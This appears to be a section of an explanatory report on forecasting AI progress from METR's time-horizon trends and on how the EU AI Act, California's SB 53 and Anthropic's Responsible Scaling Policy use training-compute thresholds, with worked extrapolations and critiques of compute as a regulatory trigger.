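The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its forecasts on METR's results. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. To get a date from this, a forecaster also needs to decide what horizon is long enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though the matching value on METR's chart might be quite different.

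A simple extrapolation, though cruder than the group's own forecasts, shows how the two assumptions interact. It starts from 16 hours in March 2026, and its possible targets are two working weeks (80 hours) and three working months (about 500 hours).

| Doubling time | Two working weeks | Three working months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Around the end of 2026 | Late 2027 |
| 4.5 months | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
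| 7 months | Mid-2027 | Early 2029 |

The choice of target moves the date by about a year at the faster rates, and by more at the slower one. The doubling time matters just as much over longer stretches, and it might change. In the group's earlier work, one forecaster gave a 45% chance that each doubling would come faster than the last, even before AI automated any of the research. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the longer target would arrive about four months sooner.

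Cotra had to guess how much compute transformative AI would need, and her guesses covered many orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from results doesn't require that figure, and it captures improvements that nobody thought to list. Astral Codex Ten notes that reasoning models made the time-horizon trend steeper in 2024, which Cotra's model had no term for. But a forecaster who knows only the trend in results can't predict when it will change again. That requires looking at the inputs too, at least to check whether developers can afford to continue.

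Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate if AI begins to speed up AI research.

### How the law adds up compute

Legislators also have to decide what to include, and companies must be able to apply their definition. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also classify a model based on its capabilities, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains.

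The Act defines cumulative compute broadly. Its recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning counts too, since it improves the model before release. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 keep this approach. Developers can estimate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, or from the model's design, with the 6ND formula.

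The wider definition could put GLM-5 over the threshold. Its pre-training took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If its reinforcement learning and synthetic data took more than about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than half as much as pre-training, the total would exceed it. Outsiders have no figure for those stages, so they cannot tell whether it does.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data matters most for small models. Suppose the reference model, with 100 billion parameters, generates 50 trillion tokens of training text for a student model with 6 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 10^25 FLOP, while training the student on it takes only 1.8 × 10^24. The student's training compute alone would be far below the EU threshold, but adding the compute for data generation puts the total above it. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train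 the reference model.

The guidelines also define when a modified model counts as a new one. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the reference model, that threshold would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning rarely uses anywhere near this much compute, although much less post-training can change a model's abilities considerably.

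California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold, though neither stage would alone. The definition does not mention synthetic data. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

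President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had earlier used 10^26 as a reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Neither the EU nor California counts the compute used to answer users after a model's release. In this respect, both laws use a narrower meaning of scale than developers do when they advertise a model's results.

### A trigger in effective compute

A threshold in FLOP doesn't account for better methods. Anthropic tried to solve this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic had to fully assess a new model if it was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. One criterion was a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by performance on tests in risky fields. The other was the accumulation of six months of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing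 out the model's abilities.

This trigger mixed the two kinds of measurement, because Anthropic measured results but expressed them in units of input, as the amount of scaling that would normally produce them. The second criterion was a calendar interval, so Anthropic didn't have to convert every post-training gain into compute. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates for compute and algorithms, effective compute grows fourfold in a little over six months, so the two criteria would have triggered assessments about equally often.

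A company can use effective compute internally because it knows its own scaling curves, but a regulator would have trouble using it. The measure depends on the chosen baseline, so two developers could report different figures for identical models, and an inspector would need both companies' private experiments to find out why.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, is a complete rewrite built on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models. It shifts the emphasis from how far a model has scaled to the risk it poses. That fits the technology better, but it leaves more to the judgement of Anthropic, which writes the reports.

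### A first filter

Caputo argues that nearly every major regulation of advanced AI, in force or in draft, assumes that more pre-training is the main source of new capabilities. If developers get their improvements from reasoning and other methods, he writes, the EU threshold may miss the models that matter unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" very broadly. The Commission's guidelines, which came after he wrote this in January 2025, address part of his objection by including fine-tuning and synthetic data, so compute for reinforcement learning now clearly counts toward the total. This does not address the compute used to produce each answer. By Ord's rule, the reference model would need only about 21 times its usual number of tokens per answer to perform like a model at the EU threshold.

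Training compute can also rank models wrongly by capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that GPT-4 did little better than guessing on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outscored experts with doctorates. R1 reportedly used about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. That estimate puts R1 below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4 is above it.

Caputo himself explains why legislators still chose compute. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so authorities can see which companies are preparing them. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model. The threshold also keeps most of the burden on a few rich companies and off small developers and users.

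On this defence, the threshold is a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and it need not rank them. A filter that put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 would still work if it selected both. The important errors are capable models that fall below the threshold. The Commission can correct these by classifying such models directly, as long as it notices them. Caputo doubts it will notice them all, because in practice officials may depend on knowing the few leading companies, and cheaper methods would let many more companies build advanced models.

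A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If methods improve threefold a year, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, slightly less than the reference model. More dangerous models can then fall below the threshold. As chips get cheaper, it also covers more models that are ordinary by current standards. Lowering the threshold would cover the dangerous models but also even more ordinary ones, and raising it would do the reverse.

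Caputo recommends that regulators also monitor data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation, and that developers disclose more about all of them. Inference compute is the hardest of these to set a threshold for. Training compute is fixed once a model is finished, but the compute used for an answer depends on who is asking and how much they are willing to pay, so the same model could exceed the threshold for some customers but not others.
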